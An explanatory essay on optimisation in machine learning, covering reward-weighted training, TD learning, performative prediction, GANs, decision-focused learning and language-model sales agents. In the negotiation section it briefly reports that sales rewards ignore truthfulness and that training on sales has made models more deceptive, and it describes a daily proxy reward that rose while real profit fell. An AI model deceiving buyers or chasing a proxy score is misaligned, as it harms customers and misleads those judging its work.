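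A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak for the model to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty counteracts the collapse only once the best answer has almost disappeared. Huang and colleagues instead make the penalty strong and reset the reference to the latest model after each round. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by e^(r/β), so after t exact rounds the model is the original one multiplied by e^(tr/β). Each round changes the model only a little, but the changes can add up without limit. If each round comes close enough to its target, the model keeps producing best answers at least half as often as the starting model did on most prompts.

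In this analysis, the penalty keeps each round's problem easy to optimise. Clipping limits the noise from a few answers with very large ratios, but it doesn't replace the penalty. The guarantees for complete algorithms mostly cover simplified models that learn only a linear layer on top of fixed features. The algorithms covered include simplified versions of PPO, GRPO and the method behind Kimi K2, which fits the logarithm of ρ to the reward minus its average and resets its reference in the same way.

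## Does every training rule follow the gradient of some objective?

Davis and Recht could derive an objective from GRPO's weights because the average update had the form of a gradient, h′(p) ∇p. Other training rules leave out part of a gradient, or move several models at once towards different goals, so there may be no single objective that training raises or lowers.

### A test for gradients

A training rule can be written as a list of functions F₁(θ), F₂(θ) and so on, one for each parameter, giving the direction and speed at which the rule moves that parameter. If the rule follows the gradient of a smooth function f, then F₁ is the slope of f with respect to θ₁, and F₂ is the slope with respect to θ₂. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the derivative of F₁ with respect to θ₂ must equal the derivative of F₂ with respect to θ₁. The same holds for every pair of parameters, so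 the matrix of these derivatives must be symmetric. Conversely, if the rule is smooth and its matrix is symmetric for all parameter values, the rule is the gradient of some function.

With two parameters, x and y, the rule (2x + y, x) is the gradient of x² + xy, and its cross-derivatives are both 1. The rule (y, −x) has cross-derivatives of 1 and −1, so it is not the gradient of any function. In tiny steps, it moves the parameters round a circle and back to where they started. If it were the gradient of some function f, f would have to rise all the way round and still finish at its starting value, which is impossible.

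A rule can fail the test and still improve an objective. Multiplying the second part of the gradient of x² + xy + y² by 10, much as Adam rescales each parameter's update, makes the cross-derivatives 1 and 10, so the rule fails. Small steps still increase the function because each part of the update keeps its sign. With only one parameter, the matrix has a single entry, so every smooth rule passes, but the function it increases may not be a useful objective.

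### The missing discount

In the earlier example of discounting, with rewards of 1, 0 and 5 and γ = 0.9, the three actions had weights of 5.05, 4.5 and 5. Trainers normally use these weights, but they do not give the gradient of the discounted total, 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5. Rewards in that total are discounted from the start of the episode, so its gradient multiplies the weight of an action taken t steps in by a further γᵗ, which gives weights of 5.05, 4.05 and 4.05.

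Practitioners drop the extra factor because, with it, the policy would learn almost nothing from the later part of an episode. At γ = 0.99, the factor would cut the weight of an action 500 steps in to 0.7% of its usual size.

Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the update without this factor need not be the gradient of any function. They revised the paper in October 2026 and kept the main result. Their counterexample has two states. In the first, the policy continues with probability p or stops with no reward. In the second, it picks the paying action, worth 1, with probability q. Each probability is the sigmoid of its own parameter, so their slopes are p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). The usual update is

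F₁ = γ p(1 − p) q

F₂ = p q(1 − q)

The γ appears in F₁ because the reward comes one step after the first action. The derivative of F₁ with respect to the second parameter is γ p(1 − p) q(1 − q), while that of F₂ with respect to the first is p(1 − p) q(1 − q). They differ by

(1 − γ) p(1 − p) q(1 − q)

which is positive whenever γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and both probabilities at one half, the two derivatives are 0.056 and 0.0625. Putting the missing factor back multiplies F₂ by γ and gives the gradient of γpq. Removing discounting altogether gives the gradient of pq. The usual update lies between the two and is the gradient of nothing.

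In this example, the update still leads to the best policy, because both of its parts are always positive and so p and q rise towards 1. Nota and Thomas built a second example where the update leads to the worst policy. One parameter sets the probability p of action A in every state, and γ is 0, so the update counts only immediate rewards. In the first state, the reward is 1 for A and −1 for B. In the second, the reward is −2 for A and 2 for B, but a later reward of 100 follows A and one of −100 follows B. Always choosing A gives a total reward of 99, and always choosing B gives −99.

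The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The sum is −2p(1 − p), so training moves towards always choosing B. The true discounted gradient would give the second state a weight of zero and move towards A. The symmetry test does not detect this error, because any update with one parameter passes it. The update here is the gradient of the discounted objective with the sign reversed, so training lowers the objective it is meant to raise. A γ of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist in long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher. The example also relies on sharing a parameter between states, which every neural network does.

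They also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, including PPO. All eight leave out the factor, and only one of the accompanying papers points this out. The A3C and ACKTR papers present the update as a gradient that it is not. The theorem doesn't apply directly to all eight algorithms, because it covers the plain update with fresh data and exact values, while several of them reuse old data or add other terms. PPO's surrogate for a single batch does have a gradient, because the batch stays fixed while the optimiser works on it.

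Nota and Thomas say it is still an open question why these methods work so well in practice. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) may give part of the answer. It shows that the usual update equals the gradient of the total undiscounted reward plus an error whose size is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the two-state example, F₂ is exactly right for the undiscounted reward and F₁ is γ times the correct value, an error of 1% at γ = 0.99. If γ rises towards 1 at least as fast as the step size falls towards zero, training has the same guarantees as gradient ascent on the undiscounted reward. The constant can be very large in long tasks, so the bound may guarantee little at a fixed γ. Methods that give every token of an answer the same weight use γ = 1, so the problem doesn't arise.

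### Temporal-difference learning

A critic could learn its predictions by ordinary regression, waiting until the end of each episode and fitting the total reward that followed each state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait. It compares the prediction for one state, v(s), with the next reward r plus the discounted prediction for the next state, v(s′):

θ ← θ + η [r + γv(s′) − v(s)] ∇v(s)

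The temporal-difference (TD) update resembles a gradient descent step on half the squared difference between the target, r + γv(s′), and the prediction, v(s). But the target also depends on the parameters θ, so the full gradient would replace ∇v(s) in the update with ∇v(s) − γ∇v(s′). TD omits the extra term because it treats the target as fixed, like a label from a dataset.

Including the missing slope makes the predictions worse even in a simple game. Suppose a coin toss sends the player to one of two rooms, and the player collects 1 in the heads room and nothing in the tails room. The correct predictions are ½ at the start, 1 in the heads room and 0 in the tails room, and TD finds them. Full gradient descent on the squared differences settles on ½, ¾ and ¼. These wrong values have an average squared difference of 1/16, compared with 1/8 for the correct ones, because they spread the change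 from the starting prediction to the final outcome over two steps.

*TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) describes TD as minimising a function that changes at every iteration. The function has two sets of parameters, one in the target and one in the prediction. Training adjusts the prediction's parameters, copies them into the target, and repeats. Whether this process converges depends on whether the target or the prediction responds more strongly to changes in its parameters.

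They illustrate this with a known example that has one parameter, w, and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The model predicts w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state always leads to the second, which repeats with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the episode. The discount factor γ is also 0.9. Fitting only the first state replaces w with 0.9 × 2w, so w grows by a factor of 1.8 each round. This happens because raising the first prediction raises its target by more. Fitting only the second state multiplies w by 0.81 each round, so w shrinks towards the correct value, 0.

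| Share of updates from the first state | Factor on w per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 | Diverges |
| Half | 1.008 | Diverges slowly |
| 1 in 11, as in real episodes | 0.83 | Converges |
| None | 0.81 | Converges |

An episode visits the first state once and the second ten times on average, which gives the third row. This fits a general result from 1997, when John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that TD converges for a linear model if the states appear in training as often as the policy visits them. The predictions it converges to are usually less accurate than the model's best possible ones, but their error is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest possible error.

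*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) gives an explanation related to the symmetry test. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. For linear TD on the states the policy visits, the symmetric part gives the gradient of a function, and the antisymmetric part adds a component at right angles to the direction of the solution. That component doesn't cancel progress towards the solution, so proofs written for gradient descent carry over almost unchanged.

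The guarantee no longer holds when three things occur together: a model that shares parameters between states, targets built from the model's own predictions, and training data from a different policy. Asadi and colleagues show that training can still converge under these conditions if the prediction responds more strongly to parameter changes than the target does, as in the last row of the table. They extend the proof to some nonlinear models and to the common practice of freezing the target for many steps. Freezing alone does not ensure convergence, because when all updates come from the first state, a longer freeze brings the growth in each round closer to the full factor of 1.8. TD can also diverge with nonlinear models even on the policy's own data, though Asadi and colleagues note that this rarely happens in practice.

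### When the model changes its own data

Supervised learning assumes that the model does not affect the data it predicts. That stops being true once people act on the predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet and drivers switch to it.

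*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would undermine themselves. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still be correct. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast comes true after publication.

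For a model with parameters θ, the quantity to minimise is the average loss on the data that appear once people use that model. Perdomo and colleagues call this the performative risk, and call the parameters that minimise it performatively optimal. Organisations usually deploy a model, collect new data, retrain and repeat, instead of minimising this risk directly. If this process converges, it reaches a performatively stable model, which is the best model for the data that its own use produces.

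Suppose a video service chooses how prominently to show cooking videos, θ, and its loss is θ²/2 − zθ. The first term is the cost of the space, and z measures how strongly a viewer responds. Exposure builds the taste, so the mean of z is 1 + θ/4. For a fixed mean of z, the best θ equals that mean, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + θ/4. Starting from 0, the service moves to 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and so on towards 4/3. Substituting the mean into the loss gives the performative risk:

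θ²/2 − (1 + θ/4)θ = θ²/4 − θ

The performative risk is lowest at θ = 2, where it is −1, compared with −0.889 at θ = 4/3. Its slope has two parts, 3θ/4 − 1 from the loss on current data and −θ/4 from the change in the data. Retraining brings the first part to zero, at θ = 4/3, and leaves out the second.

The service cannot discover its mistake from its own records. At θ = 4/3 the mean of z is also 4/3, so the setting looks correct. At the better value, θ = 2, the mean is 1.5, so the service appears to be showing too many cooking videos. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. They distinguish learning, which fits the data as they are, from steering, which moves the data to where the loss is lower. The extra gain at θ = 2 comes from steering viewers towards cooking videos. Ordinary retraining leaves out that part of the gradient, and viewers may prefer it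 that way.

Retraining by small gradient steps can also fail the symmetry test when there are several parameters. For example, if showing cooking videos builds a taste for travel videos but not the reverse, the two cross-derivatives differ.

Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than m/β, where ε is the most that the data can shift per unit change in the parameters, m is the least curvature of the loss, and β is a limit on how quickly the loss's gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/m. In the video example, m and β are both 1 and ε is ¼, so each round removes three quarters of the distance. If the mean of z were 1 + 1.5θ, each round would increase the distance by half.

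Dropping any one of the conditions can prevent convergence. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can alternate between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond. Abrupt responses can also prevent convergence. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1, and no stable prediction exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a real example of such a jump in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Public schools in Wisconsin gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff, and actual graduation rates jumped at that cutoff.

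Retraining can converge to a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/m of each other, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. If the video service restricts θ to between −3 and 3, L is 3 and the limit is 1.5, while the actual gap is 0.67. When the data respond more strongly, the limit stops being useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that for ε between half of m/β and m/β, a range in which retraining converges, the stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. This happens in the video example if the mean of z is ¾θ. Each round then multiplies θ by ¾, so θ shrinks to 0, where the performative risk, −θ²/4, is highest.

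Finding a single stable model can also be computationally intractable when ε is larger than m/β. Farina and Perdomo avoid this by letting the deployer pick at random from a set of models. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model chosen with hindsight on the same data. Gradient descent with shrinking steps is one such algorithm when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). They prove that a random choice among all the models the algorithm produced is nearly stable, however the data respond.

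In the example with no stable prediction, gradient descent hovers around ½. Predictions just above ½ lead to outcomes of 0 and those just below lead to outcomes of 1, so the average outcome is about ½ and no fixed prediction would have done better. The guarantee covers only stability, so a random mixture can be stable and still have a much higher loss than the best model.

### Several learners at once

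Sometimes each learner follows the gradient of its own objective, but the group as a whole follows the gradient of nothing. The simplest case has one function, f = xy. One learner controls x and tries to lower f, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. Their updates are

x ← x − ηy

y ← y + ηx

At x = y = 0, neither can gain by moving alone, so this is the equilibrium. The combined update direction, (−y, x), has cross-derivatives of −1 and 1. Its matrix of derivatives is entirely antisymmetric, so nothing pulls the pair towards the equilibrium, and they circle it. With steps of finite length they spiral outwards, because a straight step along the edge of a circle ends slightly outside it. Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². At η = 0.1, the pair takes about 63 steps to go round once, and the distance from the equilibrium grows by 37% each lap. At η = 0.01, it grows by about 3%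 per lap.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train two networks in this way. A generator turns random noise into images. A discriminator adjusts its parameters to better separate these images from real ones, while the generator adjusts its own to make them harder to separate. A tiny GAN reduces exactly to f = xy. Suppose the real data is always the number 0, the generator always produces x, and the discriminator gives each number u a score of y × u, where a higher score marks u as more likely to be fake. The fake then scores xy and the real number scores 0, so the discriminator raises xy and the generator lowers it. When x is positive, the discriminator raises y until positive numbers score as fake. The generator then lowers x until it is negative, and the same process repeats with the signs reversed.

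Several corrections counter the spiral. The learners can take turns, so that y responds to the new value of x. They can also look ahead with the extragradient method, published by Galina Korpelevich in 1976, in which each learner takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and then steps from the original point using those slopes. A third correction penalises the discriminator when its score changes steeply with its input. In the tiny GAN, that slope is y, so a penalty of (r/2)y² changes the second update to y ← y + η(x − ry). The penalty adds a symmetric part to the matrix that acts like friction.

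| Rule, with η = 0.1 | Distance from equilibrium after 500 steps, starting at 1 |
|---|---|
| Both move at once | 12 |
| Taking turns | About 1 |
| Looking ahead | 0.08 |
| Both move at once, penalty with r = 0.2 | About 0.08 |

In this example, the penalty r must be larger than η to overcome the outward drift, so a penalty of 0.05 would slow the spiral without reversing it.

Another remedy is to average the learners' positions. The learners circle the equilibrium, so their average position lies close to it, provided that the steps shrink enough to keep the spiral from growing. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies of two no-regret learners approach an equilibrium even if their latest strategies never do. Farina and Perdomo's random mixtures rely on the same idea. GAN trainers often produce the final images with a running average of the generator's parameters.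 This works in practice, but the theorem about no-regret learners does not guarantee it for neural networks.

Real GANs differ from f = xy in ways that weaken all these guarantees. The networks are nonlinear, and the generator often has a different objective from the discriminator's, because the shared objective has almost no slope when the discriminator easily spots the fakes. Training can then stall, cycle, or end with a generator that produces only a few kinds of image. These failures are hard to spot from the losses, since each network's loss depends on how good its opponent is at the time. The same difficulty affects bidders who learn against each other in auctions.

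## Can a model be trained on profit or cost instead of prediction error?

An economic objective is simplest when there is only one learner and no rival reacts to its decisions. Suppose a shop buys an item at 6 and sells it at 10. Demand is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and unsold items are worthless by evening. The shop must choose its stock, q, in the morning.

The shop could forecast demand and stock that amount. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 50. But average sales are q − q²/200, so the average profit from stocking q is

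10(q − q²/200) − 6q = 4q − q²/20

Stocking 50 earns 75 on average, and stocking 40 earns 80. As a forecast, 40 is worse, with an average squared error of 933 against 833 for 50. Stocking 40 still earns more because an unsold item costs the shop 6, while a missed sale costs only 4 in lost margin.

A model can learn this directly from profit. When demand exceeds the stock, one more item would have sold, so the slope of that day's profit is +4. Otherwise the extra item would have been wasted, so the slope is −6. At a stock of q these slopes average 4 − q/10, which is zero at q = 40. Gradient ascent with shrinking steps therefore settles at 40, where the shop sells out on 60% of days. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the general rule for this "newsvendor problem", which is to stock the level that demand stays below with probability (price − cost)/price, here 0.4. The model should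 therefore predict this quantile of demand rather than the mean, however accurately it could predict the mean.

Training on profit also works when sales records are incomplete. A shop that sells out records its sales but not the customers it turned away, so its data are censored. If it repeatedly set its stock to its average past sales, a stock of 50 would lead to 37.5, then to about 30.5, then to 25.8, and so on towards zero. The model's decisions shape the data it is retrained on, and the only stable point is zero stock. Using the profit slope avoids this decline because the slope depends only on whether the shop sold out, which the records show.

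### When the decision jumps

Many organisations plan operations such as delivery routes and warehouse shipments by feeding their forecasts into a linear programme, which finds the cheapest plan when all costs and limits are linear. The best plan is at a corner of the set of allowed plans. A small change in the forecasts usually leaves it at the same corner, and a larger one makes it jump to another.

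Suppose a driver can take one of two routes, which actually take 10 and 12 minutes. A model predicts 13 and 12, so the driver takes the second route and loses 2 minutes. This loss is called the regret, which is the cost of the chosen plan minus the cost of the best one. If the first prediction improves to 12.5, the regret is still 2. Once it drops below 12, the regret falls to 0. Predictions of 2 and 30 are badly wrong but also give a regret of 0. Like accuracy in classification, regret stays constant as the predictions change, except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

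Decision-focused learning trains a forecaster on the quality of the decisions it leads to, and its methods differ mainly in how they get around this zero gradient. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, replaced the regret with a surrogate called SPO+. For the two routes, with predictions a and b, it works out as

max(0, 2 + 2(a − b))

When the predicted times are 13 and 12 minutes, the SPO+ loss is 4. Its slope is +2 for the first prediction and −2 for the second, so a descent step lowers the first and raises the second. The loss reaches zero when the model predicts that the first route is at least 1 minute faster, which is half the true gap. SPO+ is convex and never smaller than the regret. Computing its slope takes one run of the solver, on costs equal to twice the predicted costs minus the true costs. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that when the decision is a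 yes-or-no label, regret becomes the classification error and SPO+ becomes the hinge loss, a standard surrogate for that error.

Smoothing replaces the jump with a gradual change. One version assumes the driver takes the first route with probability 1/(1 + e^((a − b)/τ)), where τ sets the amount of blur. At τ = 1, the average regret for predictions a = 13 and b = 12 is 1.46, and its slope with respect to a is 0.39. At τ = 0.1, the smoothed decision is almost the same as the real one, but the slope is only 0.0009. As with evolution strategies, more blur gives a more useful slope but moves the objective further from the real one.

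Implicit differentiation works well when the best decision changes smoothly with its inputs. Suppose an investor expects a return r and picks the position w that maximises rw − (k/2)w², where k sets the penalty for risk. At the best position, r − kw = 0, so a small change in r changes w by 1/k times as much. This gives the slope of the decision without tracing the solver's steps. If a limit such as w ≤ 1 holds the position in place, w doesn't respond to r and the slope is zero. In a linear programme the limits fix every quantity, so the method returns zero unless someone first adds a curved term such as (k/2)w². *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) combines differentiable solvers with surrogate losses, using the solver to minimise losses such as SPO+.

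*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) starts from the gradient of the squared error and filters out the part that cannot affect the decision. For example, if a driver is choosing between two routes and both predicted times are 3 minutes too high, the squared error is large but the driver still chooses correctly, so the filter removes that error entirely.

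Training time is a practical obstacle, because most smoothing methods run a solver for every gradient. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (Wan and Liu, 2026) derives a surrogate that needs no solver during training. It cut training time by orders of magnitude, with decisions about as good as those from the leading methods. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) benchmarks eleven methods on seven problems.

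### When better forecasts are enough

Decision-focused training helps most when the model is too simple for the data. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 data points and a driver choosing between two routes. The cost of each route follows a curve, but the model can only fit straight lines. Least squares gives lines that follow the curves closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the wrong route over a range of conditions. The lines fitted to regret match the data poorly, but they cross in the right place and lead to no mistakes on those points. In simulated route-finding problems, the advantage of SPO+ grew as the model's form became a worse match for the true relationship. A linear model trained with SPO+ also beat a random forest, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees.

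Training on profit or cost can lose its advantage, or do worse than training on prediction error, when the model is flexible enough. If costs enter the decision linearly, only the average cost of each option matters, and minimising squared error already estimates averages. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) cites theoretical comparisons in which ordinary prediction has lower regret when the model class contains the truth and there is enough data. Liu attributes this to regret discarding information. A slightly wrong forecast and a wildly wrong one have the same regret if they lead to the same decision, so the model learns less from each example.

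Since regret depends only on where decisions switch, some training examples matter more than others. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the distribution of free medicines for mothers and young children in Sierra Leone. The system forecasts demand at each clinic, then uses a linear programme to divide the national stock to minimise expected unmet demand. Training gives extra weight to clinics that are likely to run short. The government first used the system in the second quarter of 2023, in 5 randomly chosen districts out of 16. Patients there consumed 19% more of the allocated products than they would have without the system, according to a statistical estimate. The government then adopted it nationwide.

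The 19% measures the effect of the whole system, because the other districts used the older, spreadsheet-based procedure. It doesn't show how much the decision-focused weighting added, although the weighted version beat existing approaches in a test on historical data. The forecaster is a random forest, which does not learn by gradient descent, so the result supports the choice of objective rather than any particular gradient. Chung and colleagues couldn't observe unmet demand directly, so they measured consumption, which is a fair substitute as long as clinics don't hand out medicines that patients don't need.

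### Objectives that are not averages

The shop's objective is an average over days, so the slope from a few random days matches the full slope on average. Investors also care about risk, and many measures of risk are not averages over examples. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's mean return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. *Deep Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2020) describes a neural network that outputs the share of money to put in each asset, without a forecasting step. Training adjusts the network's parameters using the gradient of the Sharpe ratio over the whole trading period.

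Suppose the returns on four days are −1, 1, 2 and 6 per cent. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 2.55, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.78. Raising the third day's return from 2 to 3 increases the ratio to 0.87. A batch that holds only the second and third days, with returns of 1 and 2, has a ratio of 1.5/0.5 = 3. The same change lowers that ratio to 2/1 = 2, because the standard deviation doubles, so the gradient from this batch would push the third day's return down.

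Averaging over many small batches doesn't fix this. Over all possible pairs of these four days the ratio averages 1.24, so training on pairs optimises a different objective from the one the investor chose. *DeePM* (2026), a portfolio management system, avoids this problem when a large batch doesn't fit in a chip's memory. It computes the mean and spread over the whole batch and uses them to calculate the ratio's slope with respect to each return. It then backpropagates those slopes in small pieces, which gives exactly the full-batch gradient. *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading* (2025) uses mini-batch estimates, and its convergence analysis requires the ratio's denominator to stay away from zero.

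Even with the exact gradient, training can reduce the return on an unusually good day. Raising the best day's return from 6 to 7 per cent lowers the four-day ratio from 0.78 to 0.76, because the ratio penalises unusually good days as well as bad ones. Other objectives depend only on bad outcomes. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) minimises conditional value at risk, the average regret over the worst cases. If those are the worst 5 per cent, only about one example in a batch of 20 contributes to the gradient.

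Deep hedging, which Hans Buehler and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same approach to options. A bank that has sold an option owes a payment that depends on a future price, and it trades the underlying asset to offset that payment. A neural network chooses the trades along many simulated price paths, and training minimises a measure of the risk of the final loss, including trading costs. Because the simulation assumes that the bank's trades don't move the price, the slope of the final profit with respect to each position is the next price change less any trading cost, and pathwise gradients work well. The network's performance in real markets depends on how realistic the simulated prices are, and the assumption about trades fails in a crisis, when they do move the market.

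### Setting prices

Prices are harder to learn than stock levels because customers react to them. A shop that charged 20 knows how many people bought at 20, but not how many would have bought at 25, so its records don't show how revenue changes with price. The usual remedy is to train a model to predict revenue from price, then use that model's gradient to adjust the price towards higher predicted revenue.

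The predictor may be wrong at prices the shop has never charged. Suppose demand is 100 − 2p at price p, so revenue is highest at a price of 25. A shop that has only ever charged 10 and 20 has earned revenues of 800 and 1,200. A straight line through those points rises by 40 for each unit of price, so gradient ascent on it would raise the price without limit. At a price of 40, the line predicts revenue of 2,000, but the real revenue is 800.

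Subramanian, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Triple-Head Price Optimization (C3PO) Network for Discrete-Choice Models*, added several safeguards against such errors. They trained a neural network on simulated markets, with one part learning to copy the best prices and another to predict revenue. Once the revenue predictions were accurate enough, they froze the revenue part and used its gradient to adjust prices towards higher predicted revenue. Estimates of customers' sensitivity to price keep the outputs plausible, and a final layer adjusts prices towards meeting the seller's limits. In simulations, this raised expected revenue by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points over a standard model of customer choice.

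Those simulations used markets where the standard model had the wrong form, which is where gains are likely to be largest. In tests on medical tenders and airline extras, Subramanian and colleagues measured how often the network correctly recommended raising or lowering a price, which is weaker evidence than revenue. The simulations also leave out rival sellers, even though pricing agents that learn against each other can end up colluding.

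### Agents that bargain

Money can also serve as the reward for a language model agent, using the score-function methods described earlier. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to sell three similar products by negotiating with three simulated buyers. Each buyer wanted at most one product and kept their valuations of the products private. The seller could send only seven messages in total. Its reward was its profit on the products it sold, divided by the profit from selling all three at list price. Breaking a rule, such as quoting a price below cost, ended the game with a reward of −1.

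In one example, the seller gets $140 for a video recorder that cost $55.99, a profit of $84.01. Selling all three products at list price would have made a profit of $277.91, so this sale adds 84.01/277.91, or 0.30, to the reward. The table gives average results for products the seller was not trained on.

| Seller | Reward | Share of possible profit captured in valid games | Products sold | Games lost to a broken rule |
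|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-billion model, untrained | −0.329 | 0.184 | 66.2% | 43.3% |
| 30-billion model, trained | +0.407 | 0.425 | 64.7% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.379 | 0.379 | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.369 | 0.392 | 73.4% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.309 | 0.315 | 78.1% | 0.4% |

About two thirds of the rise from −0.329 to +0.407 came from learning the rules. If training had cut rule-breaking to 1.3% and left the bargaining unchanged, the reward would have reached about +0.17. The rest came from commercial skill. The trained seller closed fewer deals than the larger general-purpose models but made more on each, and 69% of its sales went to the buyer who valued the product most, up from 54% before training. The general-purpose models had no training on this game, so the comparison shows what specialised practice can add to a small model but gives little indication of how the larger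 ones would do with the same practice.

The reward counts only the seller's gain. The buyer in the example valued the recorder at $147.60, so the sale at $140 left them $7.60 better off. A price of $120 would have created the same total gain and left the buyer $27.60 better off, but the seller's reward would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.23. Gradient ascent on this reward therefore pushes the seller to take a larger share of the gain as well as to find better matches. The formula also ignores whether the seller's statements are true. In other experiments, training on sales has made models more deceptive.

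The details of a bargaining reward also determine which deals a model learns to refuse. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then restored the deals but reduced that share. They attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish sensible refusals from bad acceptances. In *Learning to Sell*, walking away earned 0 and quoting below cost earned −1, so the seller could learn the difference.

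Sometimes profit cannot be observed because it depends on advice that no one has followed. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give business advice, using scores from another language model that checked each recommendation against criteria such as citing a real figure and naming the main risk. They then matched the recommendations to types of action in past business records and estimated how those actions had affected gross profit. The estimated gain was 0.0170 before training, 0.0228 after it, and 0.0104 for the best commercial model. But the untrained model had ranked last on the language model's scores and second on estimated profit, so the two measures can disagree badly. The profit estimates also rely on historical data, which cannot fully separate the effect of an action from the effect of the kind of business that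 takes it.

### Ninety days of buying vegetables

Profit is even harder to learn from when decisions have delayed effects. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulated wholesaler of fresh produce that an agent runs for 90 days. Each morning the agent reads the business's records, orders from suppliers and decides whether to buy emergency stock, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, to fill customer orders that would otherwise fall short. Customers who repeatedly receive too little reduce their orders weeks later, and sales records understate demand whenever shelves are empty. Of 16 leading models, only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

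Before training on whole quarters, Bansal and colleagues tried a daily proxy reward. Each morning, a model decided how many onions to reorder and was rewarded by the estimated margin on that decision alone. The daily score rose reliably, but profit over the full 90 days fell. Products on the same truck share delivery fees, old stock spoils on later days, and all orders draw on the same cash, so the best onion order in isolation could harm the business.

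They therefore based the reward on the result of the whole quarter. They restored a saved morning from late in an earlier run and had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model finish the quarter four times from that point. All four attempts faced the same later random events as each other, which removed much of the luck from the comparison. An attempt earned 1 if its final profit beat the earlier run's and 0 otherwise, and they weighted the attempts using MaxRL, the method of Tajwar and colleagues.

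Using profit in dollars as the reward had worked worse than the yes-or-no reward. A run that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000. If one of four attempts crashes and the other three each lose $20,000, each survivor is compared with the other attempts' average of −$35,000 and gets an advantage of +$15,000. Training then reinforces mediocre play, even if the saved run did far better. Over the same four updates, the share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% for the yes-or-no reward. The two versions also scaled the advantages differently, so the size of the reward may not explain the whole gap.

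Bansal and colleagues then tested the model on a business it had not trained on, for 12 quarters before training and 12 after, with identical instructions. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 3 of 12 to 1 of 12. This is weak evidence, because if training had no effect and the four bad quarters fell at random, the untrained model would have at least three of them about 30% of the time. The change in behaviour was clearer. The untrained model switched off its protection for customers 5.8 times a quarter, and the trained one did so once. Keeping the protection on was expensive because the trained model held too little stock and spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra.

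Average quarterly profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, but both versions lost money, $5,984 a quarter before training and $4,495 after. With this much noise, it would take about 28 quarters of data from each version for an improvement of this size to be two standard errors above zero. A simulator can generate that data easily, but a real wholesaler would need seven years for each version.

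## Can gradient methods find where a market settles?

In 1874 the French economist Léon Walras described how prices in a market could reach equilibrium. The price of each good rises while buyers want more of it than sellers offer, falls while they want less, and stops changing when demand equals supply. Economists call this process tâtonnement, French for groping. Excess demand is demand minus supply, and at equilibrium prices it is zero for every good.

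In some markets, Walras's rule is gradient descent. In *Tatonnement Beyond Gross Substitutes?*, Cheung, Cole and Devanur studied markets in which excess demand is the negative gradient of a convex function of the prices. A descent step on that function therefore raises a price exactly when demand exceeds supply.

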